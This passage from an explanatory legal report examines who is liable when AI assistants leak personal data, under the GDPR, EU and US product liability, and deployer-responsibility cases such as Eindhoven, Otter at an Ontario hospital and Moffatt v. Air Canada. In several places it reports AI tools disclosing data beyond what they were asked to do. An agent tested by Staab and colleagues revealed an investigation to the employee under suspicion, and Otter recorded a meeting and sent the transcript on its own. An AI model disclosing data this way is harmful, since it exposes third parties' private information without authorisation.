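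The letter's mention of the sister's inherited condition raises a legal problem even if nobody shares anything. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data without explicit consent or another listed exception, and she has not consented. If the duty in *Russmedia* applied when an assistant receives data, the assistant would have to establish whose condition it was and whether she consented before it could help with the letter. Much ordinary use of assistants would then be unlawful, since people often ask about their relatives, patients and colleagues. Courts will probably avoid that result by tying the duty to publication, but they would still have to explain what makes the developer's use of her data lawful.

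Commentators disagree about the judgment's reach even for ordinary websites, as Verfassungsblog describes. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, suggested that the Court might have "casually dismantled 80%" of the Digital Services Act, the EU law that now contains the protections for hosts. Lawyers at Bird & Bird thought the ruling might be limited to intentionally harmful sexual content, and another reading would confine it to online marketplaces. Under either narrower reading, the checks don't apply to assistants. In the UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, courts may consider the judgment but are not bound by it, as Woods explains.

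The CJEU's treatment of security is a safer guide, because Article 32 applies to every controller, whether or not it publishes anything. The Court expected Russmedia to plan for copying by outsiders it did not control. It would be odd to expect less of a developer whose own software moved the data from one customer to another.

### Italy's fine and its annulment

Italy came closest to applying these rules to a chatbot developer. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). Press reports of the bug led Italy's regulator, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to its decision (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. By 28 April the Garante was satisfied with OpenAI's changes, which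 included a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training (*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, 2025).

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Chiara's *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (2025) reports that the Garante announced the fine on 20 December. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists five infringements. Only one concerned the leak, which OpenAI had failed to report to the regulator. The others were training without a legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy, the absence of age checks, and the failure to run a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. Even if the court had not annulled it, the decision would have done little to settle who should be held responsible for the exposed titles.

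The Italian decision did not stand, because of a rule about which regulator may act. Under the EU's one-stop shop, the regulator in the country where a company has its main establishment takes the lead on processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the bug occurred, but it set up an Irish subsidiary four days later. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the decision.

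The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the judge decided the case on jurisdiction alone. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. The opinion concerns "mainly" continuing infringements, and the judge took "mainly" to mean that it also covers finished ones.

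The Rome court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take over the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, from a French university research group on AI regulation, questions whether it can, because a lead authority has power over a company through the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none there when it launched ChatGPT. If Ireland can't, there might be no authority able to punish what happened in those months. The article gives the hypothetical example of DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately, opening an EU office a month before one of them issues a fine. On the Rome court's reasoning, all those cases would pass to a single country that might have no power over past conduct.

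Despite the annulment, the patient in case A can still claim compensation in court, and the GDPR allows data subjects to sue in the country where they live, whichever regulator is in the lead. But the patient loses the help of a regulator's findings. A regulator can demand internal documents, and a final decision that a developer broke the law would make the first of the three conditions in Article 82 much easier to prove.

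Few such decisions exist. In March 2026, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted no other final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch. The Garante has since fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. The news agency Radiocor (2026) lists faults including a poor privacy notice and the late appointment of an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of companies with no establishment in the EU. The lack of an EU establishment would explain why Italy could still act.

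### How Ireland uses its lead

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now the lead data protection regulator for many of the largest technology companies, and much of its work on AI happens before a product launches. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a supervision service, separate from its formal inquiries, in which companies voluntarily discuss planned products and the regulator presses for changes.

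On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email or messaging accounts, and had now committed not to. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and contrary to the GDPR. The regulator noted that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know the agent exists. It put the burden on the companies even though each user had chosen to connect the agent to the mailbox, applying the taskforce's reasoning to a newer product.

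These commitments can prevent harm sooner than a fine that takes 20 months to impose and is annulled 16 months later. But they concern training, so they would not have stopped the agent in the trial by Staab and colleagues that revealed an investigation to the employee under suspicion. They also compensate nobody and leave no ruling for a court to follow. The regulator still advises people to learn how to opt out of training, so users must do some of the work of protecting their data.

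### Iruda

A South Korean developer has paid a fine and been ordered to compensate people for misusing private chats. Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, ran apps that analysed relationships. Users uploaded their conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk, and the apps estimated how much affection the other person felt. The company used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 users, to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old woman that it launched in December 2020. Iruda chose its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written to people they knew. Users soon noticed what looked like real names and addresses in its answers, and Scatter Lab withdrew it within weeks.

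In April 2021 Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties on Scatter Lab totalling 103.3 million won, a little over $90,000 at the time. The company cited the privacy policy that users accepted by logging in, which mentioned developing new services. The Commission replied that people who had uploaded messages to an app about relationships could not have expected them to be used for a chatbot. It also found that the company had not removed or encrypted names, telephone numbers and addresses before training.

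Four years later, in June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay each successful claimant between 100,000 and 400,000 won in compensation (roughly $70 to $300), with more for those whose sensitive information it had used.

Korean law differs from the GDPR in detail, but it also makes the company prove that it was not at fault. The users had uploaded everything themselves, for their own purposes, but that did not make them responsible for what Scatter Lab did next. The other half of each conversation came from people who may never have heard of the app and were in the same position as the patient's sister. The sums were small, and few people would go to court alone for $300, though the patient in case A has a better reason to try because there is a $10,000 contract to point to.

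### Data that the developer cannot recognise

Developers object that they cannot comply with duties that depend on facts they don't have. When a letter mentions epilepsy, the software can't determine whether the patient, a sister or a character in a novel has it. The objection is sound where the law depends on whose data it is, as with consent, but much weaker against the duties that matter most in a leak. A developer can delete old chats, keep each customer's memory separate and leave chats out of training without knowing what any of them contain. It only has to assume that some contain diagnoses, as the taskforce told it to.

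A related worry is that liability would make companies watch their users more closely. A developer that must answer for sensitive data has a reason to scan for it, and one that must know whose data it holds has a reason to ask users who they are. Korpisaari sees a paradox in *Russmedia*, since platforms may collect more identity data in order to protect privacy. She adds that people often want to be anonymous when they ask about an illness, which they also do with assistants. EU law forbids member states to make hosts monitor everything their users post. The CJEU denied that the checks it required amounted to such monitoring, but Woods observes that it did not explain why, and it is hard to see how a site could find the sensitive advertisements without scanning them all.

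This is a good argument against extending the *Russmedia* checks to private chats, but a weaker one against making developers liable for leaks. A company can reduce its liability for leaks by holding less data, which requires no monitoring. If it wants to keep chats for training, it needs to filter them, which means at least a machine has to read them. The extra monitoring would then result from the company's decision to train on the chats.

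### Whether the user is a controller too

The definition of a controller includes individuals, so a developer could argue that the user is a controller because the user decided why and how to use the data in a prompt. The patient did choose to write to the insurer and to mention the sister. If the patient is a controller, the sister might have a claim against the patient.

She would usually not be a controller, because the GDPR does not apply to what individuals do in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", and a letter to one's own health insurer is clearly personal. Moerel and Storm take the limits of this exemption from advice that European regulators gave about social networks in 2009. Under that advice, users could lose the exemption if they acted for a company, pursued commercial, political or charitable goals, or opened their profile to everyone on the network. A self-employed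 therapist who pastes client notes into a consumer assistant would therefore be a controller, and so might someone who publishes a chat about a relative. The clerk in case B isn't acting privately either, but the clinic would normally be the controller for what its staff do on its behalf.

Moerel and Storm warn that treating users as controllers could leave nobody responsible for the data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that language models contain no personal data, so the organisation deploying a chatbot, not the model's provider, should handle people's requests about inputs and outputs. If the same reasoning made consumers responsible for their own chats, the household exemption would release them from that responsibility. But in a consumer service the developer also runs the chatbot, so it could count as the deployer in Hamburg's sense. The GDPR's preamble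 also states that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household activities.

The developer remains responsible even when the user is also a controller. In *Russmedia*, both the anonymous advertiser and the company were controllers. The therapist may have had no right to paste in the notes, and a client could sue over that, but the client could also sue the developer if it showed the notes to a stranger.

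Data protection law has a larger gap on the developer's side. A company can publish a model for others to download, and a clinic can run it on its own computers without sending the company any data. If the assistant then leaks a patient's diagnosis, the company is neither controller nor processor of that data, because it never handled the diagnosis or decided how it would be used. The patient therefore has no claim against the company under Article 82, even if a flaw in the model caused the leak.

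## The view that a leaking assistant is a defective product

Data protection law leaves a gap when a company only publishes a model. Product liability may fill that gap, because it makes a manufacturer liable to a person injured by its faulty product, even if the two never dealt with each other. On this view, an assistant that shows a patient's diagnosis to a stranger is a faulty product, like a kettle with bad wiring.

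Under this view, the patient has to prove that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, rather than that someone was careless. If it was, the developer generally cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. People who would rather blame the user object that this turns developers into insurers. Supporters of product liability accept that, because the manufacturer can redesign the product and spread the cost of accidents across its customers, while the injured person can do neither.

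### Software as a product in the EU

The EU has adopted this approach for software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive that left it uncertain whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software whether it runs on the user's device or, like most assistants, in the cloud. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. The directive also covers free assistants if the developer supplies them in the course of business.

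The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover the contents of an e-book. A developer might argue that a chatbot's mistaken answer is also only information. That argument doesn't apply well to a leak, because the diagnosis was accurate but the software showed it to the wrong person.

The directive also leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a university publishes a model on those terms and the clinic downloads it, the patient cannot sue the university under the directive. A company that builds the same model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product.

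According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older assistants stay under the 1985 directive until someone substantially modifies them, which can include a software update. Where product safety rules set no threshold, an update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A developer that adds a shared memory to an old assistant in 2027 might bring it under the new rules, unless the developer's first risk assessment had foreseen that change.

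Individuals generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has made it national law. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill.

### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or than the law requires. The standard is what the public at large has a right to expect, so a patient who is unusually anxious about privacy gets no higher protection. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, who it is for, what it can learn after release and which other products it will connect to.

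Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling users not to enter confidential information would not excuse a faulty memory feature. A contract also cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the "as is" clauses that Pandit and colleagues found in chatbot terms would not affect that person's claim.

It is harder to say how much safety the public may expect. All six models that Staab and colleagues tested leaked something in at least a tenth of their tasks, and a developer could argue that nobody can expect an assistant to do better than the best ones available. The directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific knowledge of the time, does not cover known defects that nobody has managed to fix, and researchers have been publishing leak rates for some time.

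### Proof and the victim's own fault

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but under Articles 9 and 10 a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume one if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, and an assistant showing one user's diagnosis to a stranger seems a fair equivalent.

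If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. That would help a patient who suspects the diagnosis leaked through the model's training, which is very hard to prove from outside. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. In case A the developer would argue that the user was at fault for including their name in the letter, though that is hardly careless in a letter to an insurer. In case B the clerk's mistakes would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, because the clerk is a third party for whom the patient is not responsible.

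### Why the directive does not cover the lost contract

The patient's claim in the clinic case fails on the type of damage, though it looks strong on the points covered so far. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, along with damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. The preamble distinguishes destroying data from leaking it, and adds that pure economic loss and privacy infringements "should not by themselves trigger liability". The patient lost privacy and a $10,000 contract, and the directive compensates for neither. The claim in case A fails for the same reason.

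Under the directive, the patient could recover the cost of restoring family photographs if the clinic's assistant erased the only copy, but oddly would recover nothing if it showed the patient's diagnosis to a stranger. The EU's reason is that the GDPR already provides compensation for leaks, and the directive leaves those claims untouched. However, GDPR claims don't help the patient against a company that only published the model.

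A leak can fall under the directive if it leads to physical or psychiatric injury. If the assistant reveals the patient's address and a violent former partner uses it to find and attack them, the patient could claim for the injuries and the income lost while recovering. The attacker's role would not reduce the developer's liability. If the exposure causes a diagnosed depression, the patient could claim therapy costs, but still not the lost contract, because the client cancelled over the news rather than the illness.

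The restriction also affects AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money they lose. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped with these harms. For claims based on fault, it would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to prove that a defendant's fault caused the harm. National law would have decided which kinds of damage counted, so a claim over lost privacy could have benefited.

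The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. That left the product directive as the main standard, which Law360 calls the prevailing benchmark for AI-related product liability in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In its work programme, the Commission gave a narrower reason, that it did not expect agreement on the text.

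In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI, already provides a full rulebook. The Act sets duties and fines but gives victims no general right to compensation.

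### Whether American courts treat chatbots as products

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. A design is defective under the *consumer expectations* test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The *risk-utility* test weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and usually requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. California lets claimants use either test.

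The patient would probably do well under the consumer expectations test, since few people expect an assistant to show their diagnosis to strangers. Under the risk-utility test, the patient could propose a separate memory for each person as an alternative design. The clinic's developer would answer that sharing makes the assistant more useful, and the trials by Gupta and colleagues give that claim some support. Usefulness is a good reason to share information among a patient's own care team, but not with somebody booking an appointment.

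Before applying either test, a court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim, holding that the app was a product to the extent that the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it (Winston & Strawn, 2025).

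That distinction fits a leak better than it fit *Garcia*. The boy's mother complained partly about what the chatbot told him, which a company can defend as speech, while the patient complains about how the app stores entries and who can retrieve them.

The ruling has limited authority, though, because it came before any evidence was heard and the parties later settled. Mondaq describes the question of whether the chatbot was a product as still open. OpenAI is contesting the issue in other suits. In a group of Californian cases, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service". According to National Law Review, that argument would decide the matter if a court accepted it, because product liability traditionally does not apply to services. OpenAI has also told a federal court in Florida, in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360's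 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

### The economic loss rule

Even if the assistant is a product, the patient faces much the same obstacle as in Europe. Under the *economic loss rule*, a person who has lost only money, without injury to themselves or damage to other property, generally cannot recover it through product liability. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that buyers can protect themselves against such losses by contract, and that manufacturers would otherwise face liability without clear limit.

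Neither patient can do much with that advice. The patient in case A has a contract, but the developer wrote it and filled it with disclaimers, and the patient in case B has no contract with the developer.

Winning the argument that a chatbot is a product may even hurt the patient. In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), Florida's Supreme Court held that the economic loss rule applies only in product liability cases. A patient in Florida who sued over the lost $10,000 would make the rule apply by calling the assistant a product.

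An ordinary negligence claim may have a better chance in some states. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let a hospital group's employees sue for financial losses after hackers stole their personal data, because the employer's duty to protect the data did not come from a contract. The patient would then have to prove carelessness, and the more obvious defendant would be the clinic.

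### Bills in Congress

Several American politicians want to settle by statute whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the best-known bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a claimant could point to a reasonable alternative design or argue that the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not expressly define. Developers could be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had taken "all possible care", and could not use contracts to waive users' rights.

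The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would put a duty of care on developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). In October Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties, such as the patient in case B, to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published a model bill for states that names the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

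A statute that calls an assistant a product would not help the patient unless it also let people recover purely financial losses. Hawley defended his bill by comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, and van Sparrentak used the example of an exploding charger. Both objects cause physical harm, which product law already covers.

### Whether a product can be defective if its behaviour depends on the user

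An assistant, unlike a kettle, behaves differently depending on what the user types, so developers can argue that a bad result reflects the request and not the design. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a system can keep changing after release, so a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later, which makes it hard to identify a fixed design to judge.

The usual reply is that manufacturers must design for the way people actually behave. Under the directive, foreseeable use includes "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour" and some misuse, such as the mistakes of a machine operator who loses concentration. Most American states likewise expect manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse. The clerk in case B did not misuse the assistant, since it prompted for a diagnosis and the clerk supplied one. In the EU, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop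 unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and for defects that arise after release from software it still controls.

The reply works best for stored data. If the app searches only the user's own entries, no request can make it retrieve someone else's stored diagnosis. A developer that leaves out this restriction has made a design choice, and the stranger's prompt is irrelevant.

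This view works less well for an agent that decides what to put in an email. If a user tells the agent to send a colleague the whole file and it does, the product has not failed. But the agent that revealed an investigation to the employee under suspicion had a user who only asked it to schedule a meeting. Many vaguer requests fall between these two, and a careful human assistant might also misjudge what to include. A developer can test thousands of ordinary requests before release and measure how often the agent discloses too much, as Staab and colleagues did. A court would still have to decide how many mistakes make the agent defective, and neither the directive nor the American tests set a number.

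## The view that the deploying organisation should answer

The patient in case B has limited claims against the developer, because the EU's product directive does not cover a lost contract and the developer is usually just a processor under the GDPR. The clinic is the more obvious party to sue. It decided that staff would write insurance letters with an assistant, picked the product, accepted or changed its settings, and told the clerk how to use it. It also collected the patient's details, whereas the patient may never have heard of the developer. For these reasons, some lawyers, regulators and AI experts would hold the deployer responsible for a leak even when the fault is in software someone else wrote.

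In case A the view changes nothing, because the developer runs the service itself and so is its own deployer.

### An expert's argument and a panel's vote

One of the fullest versions of the argument is an anonymous comment in a survey. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees everyone's anonymous scores and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 106 listed privacy as one of them. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Responsibility combined an actor's obligation to deal with the risk, its ability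 to do so and its part in causing the harm, according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The expert, who had worked for a deployer, held deployers primarily responsible for privacy leaks, arguing that "responsibility should track control over exposure and privity with the data subject". Privity means a direct legal relationship. A deployer chooses the supplier and can insist on terms that forbid training on its data or keeping it. It decides what the system logs and for how long, whether a filter strips personal details from prompts, and who can search which records. It also trains the staff. The expert thought the model's developer should supply safe defaults, but the developer doesn't know what the deployer sends or has promised its customers.

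Another expert made a similar point about security weaknesses, which the survey treats as a separate risk that includes data breaches. This person wrote that the weakness is in the system around the model, and that nobody should expect a model to secure itself. The expert accepted that a developer offering its model as a service is also a deployer, so many of the largest AI companies would also be responsible under this view.

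The panel as a whole rated deployers moderately to highly responsible, but it gave more responsibility to developers of general-purpose models, whose median score was 4 or 5 across nearly all 24 risks. It scored governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high as developers. This is weak evidence against the deployer view because the pattern covers all the risks together, and an expert thinking about bioweapons or a race between AI companies has little reason to blame a clinic. The panel was also asked who ought to address each risk, not who should compensate a person whose diagnosis got out.

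### The Dutch rule on staff and chatbots

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has applied the view to ordinary workplaces. Its *Caution* (2024) describes two of several breaches that organisations had recently reported. In one, someone at a family doctors' practice broke its rules by giving a chatbot medical details about patients. In the other, a telecommunications worker gave a chatbot a file that included customers' addresses. The medical data ended up on the chatbot company's servers, and the company may have used it for training, according to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024).

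This can count as a breach even if nobody outside the chatbot companies has seen the data. The GDPR's definition, quoted in the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the guidance, covers a breach of security that leads to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The authority treats the chatbot company as the unauthorised recipient, so on that reading the harm to the data subject begins when the employee submits the data, before any stranger asks about insurance letters.

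*Preventing and reporting a data breach*, a guide for businesses from the Dutch cyber security centre (NCSC), explains that employers are responsible under the GDPR for how their staff process personal data at work, and that typing data into an AI tool is processing whether or not the tool stores it. If a breach could have consequences for the people concerned, the employer must tell them, and must also tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, adds that an employer that fails to notify may face a fine.

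Under the guidance, whether entering personal data into a chatbot counts as a data breach depends on the organisation's own policy. If the policy allows staff to use the chatbot, the authority says, entering the data is not a breach, although it is often illegal. This is because a breach means the organisation has lost control of its data. A clinic that approved the tool has not lost control, but it still needs a legal ground for sharing the data and a proper contract with the supplier. The clinic is responsible whether or not it banned chatbots, and a ban mainly affects which rule it has broken.

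A larger example followed in Eindhoven, where the municipality announced in December 2025 that staff had uploaded files containing personal data to public AI sites such as ChatGPT. It had examined a 30-day period that autumn and found documents about children receiving youth care, job applicants' CVs and internal reports about employees. It could not establish what staff had uploaded before then. The municipality reported the breach, blocked the public sites, left staff with Microsoft's Copilot inside its own secured systems, and asked OpenAI to delete the files. Residents cannot choose another municipality to provide these services, so they depended on how this one supervised its staff.

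### Whether the employer can blame the employee

An organisation that has to report a breach doesn't necessarily have to pay compensation for it. An employer might argue that it had sensible rules and one person ignored them. The Court of Justice considered that defence in April 2024, in case C-741/21, *GP v juris*. Juris runs a German legal database. A lawyer who subscribed to it had told the company in writing to stop sending him marketing, but it sent him more. Juris said that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed instructions.

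The Court held that a controller cannot avoid liability just by blaming someone acting under its authority. The GDPR requires controllers to make sure that such people handle data only on instructions, so the controller must check that they follow its instructions. As in the Bulgarian tax case, the controller has to prove that its own breach of duty did not cause the damage. The Court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if an employee's disobedience were enough to avoid liability.

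The ruling doesn't make employers pay for every mistake. In the Bulgarian case the Court had also held that a leak alone does not prove that security was inadequate. A clinic that had blocked public chatbots on its computers, trained its staff and checked for misuse could argue that it had broken no duty, which would be harder for a clinic that had only sent round an email.

An employer's liability is also limited when an employee acts against it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, since he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business. That reasoning would rarely help a deployer in a chatbot case, because a clerk who pastes a patient's file into ChatGPT to finish a letter sooner is still doing the clinic's work.

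### Cases in Canada and Australia

Regulators and agencies outside the EU have also looked first to the organisation that held the data. In September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss seven liver patients. A physician who had left the hospital in 2023 was still on the calendar invitation at his personal email address, and he had recently installed Otter, an AI tool that records and transcribes meetings. Otter joined the meeting by itself, recorded it, and emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to all 65 people invited, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

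The hospital reported the breach to Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, asked the recipients to delete the email and told the former physician to remove the tool. The Commissioner's office did not fine the hospital but recommended that it ask Otter's maker to delete the recording, make hosts admit participants from a virtual waiting room, and take departing staff off invitations promptly. All three take little money or effort, and the third would have prevented the leak without requiring any knowledge of AI.

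In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without permission. It had more than 12,000 rows about applicants to a programme that buys, raises or strengthens homes in the Northern Rivers region, which flooded badly in 2022. The data included names, addresses, contact details and some health information. The agency told the public in October and estimated that up to 3,000 people might be affected. Investigators found no sign that the data had become public. The agency apologised, tightened its rules on unapproved AI tools, and offered to pay to replace any compromised identity documents. Under the state's privacy law, a tribunal can also order an agency to pay a person up to A$40,000.

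In both cases the organisation had not chosen the tool, and the hospital didn't know it was in the room. The expert in the Delphi study would hold deployers responsible because they select and configure the assistant, but that reason doesn't apply here. The hospital and the agency answered because they held the information and decided who could access it. The Dutch guidance uses the same basis for responsibility, which is broader than deployment and also covers an organisation that leaves its staff to find their own tools.

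*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, concerned a chatbot that the company had chosen to use. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site said that the discount could not be claimed after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called a "remarkable submission".

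The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on. It saw no reason for Moffatt to have checked one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and Moffatt's complaint was about wrong information, not a leak. Still, the clinic in case B would have trouble distancing itself from an assistant that asked for the patient's diagnosis in the clinic's name.

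### The American health-privacy rule

American law comes closest to writing the deployer view into statute in its treatment of medical data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 and the rules under it apply to *covered entities*, which are health insurers, the clearing houses that process medical bills, and most doctors, clinics and hospitals. A company that handles patients' information for one of them is a *business associate*. Before a covered entity gives such a company any patient data, the two must sign a contract that limits what the company may do with the data and requires the company to protect it.

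Under these rules the clinic in case B is a covered entity, the clerk is part of its workforce, and the developer is a business associate. Since 2013 a business associate has also been directly liable to the government for poor security and for using data in ways that the contract or the rules forbid. The largest AI developers offer business associate contracts to business customers, though not for every product.

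If the clerk uses a consumer chatbot instead, there is no contract, and the clinic has broken the rule by sharing the data, whatever happens to it later. The government has enforced this strictly in cases involving ordinary suppliers. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic, a practice in North Carolina, paid $750,000 after it gave X-ray films and other information about 17,300 patients to a supplier without first signing a contract.

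The developer of the consumer chatbot may not know that it has received a clinic's data. According to the US health department's 2016 guidance on cloud computing, a cloud company that unknowingly holds such data generally has a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known.

HIPAA's protection depends on which organisation holds the data, so it doesn't cover people who type their own diagnosis into a consumer assistant, as in case A. A patient who copies a hospital letter into ChatGPT takes the information outside the rule, although it was protected on the hospital's computer. Other laws cover part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, requires some health apps outside HIPAA to report breaches, and Washington State passed a law in 2023 that lets consumers sue over misuse of health data.

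The other gap also affects case B. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, and any fine goes to the government, so the patient with the lost contract has to use state law to seek compensation. In *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014), Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue a clinic that had sent her medical file to a court without her permission, and held that HIPAA's rules could help show what care a clinic should take. A patient in a state that follows this approach could use the missing contract as evidence of the clinic's negligence.

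### Small organisations that cannot inspect the model

The expert assumes the deployer can use the listed controls. A hospital chain can negotiate how long a supplier keeps its data and pay people to test an assistant before staff use it. A four-doctor clinic buys a subscription on standard terms and gets a page of settings. It can't inspect how the memory feature searches stored data or retrain the model.

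Any clinic can instruct its assistant to protect privacy, but such an instruction barely helped in tests by Staab and colleagues. Turning memory off looks more useful, since GPT-5.6 Sol leaked much less without it in trials by Gupta and colleagues. A small clinic may therefore be able to reduce leaks considerably with one setting, provided that the developer offers it and explains what it does. If the developer does neither, it is hard to say that the clinic controlled the exposure.

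EU law makes little allowance for this. The GDPR requires controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, a small controller's weak bargaining position does not justify accepting terms that break data protection law. Under Article 82, the developer's faulty memory feature also counts against the clinic, and the Court of Justice hasn't settled whether choosing a supplier carefully is a sufficient defence.

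In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the Court held that regulators can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, but not if the processor used the data for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to. If the developer secretly trained a model on the clinic's letters, the clinic should escape a fine for the training.

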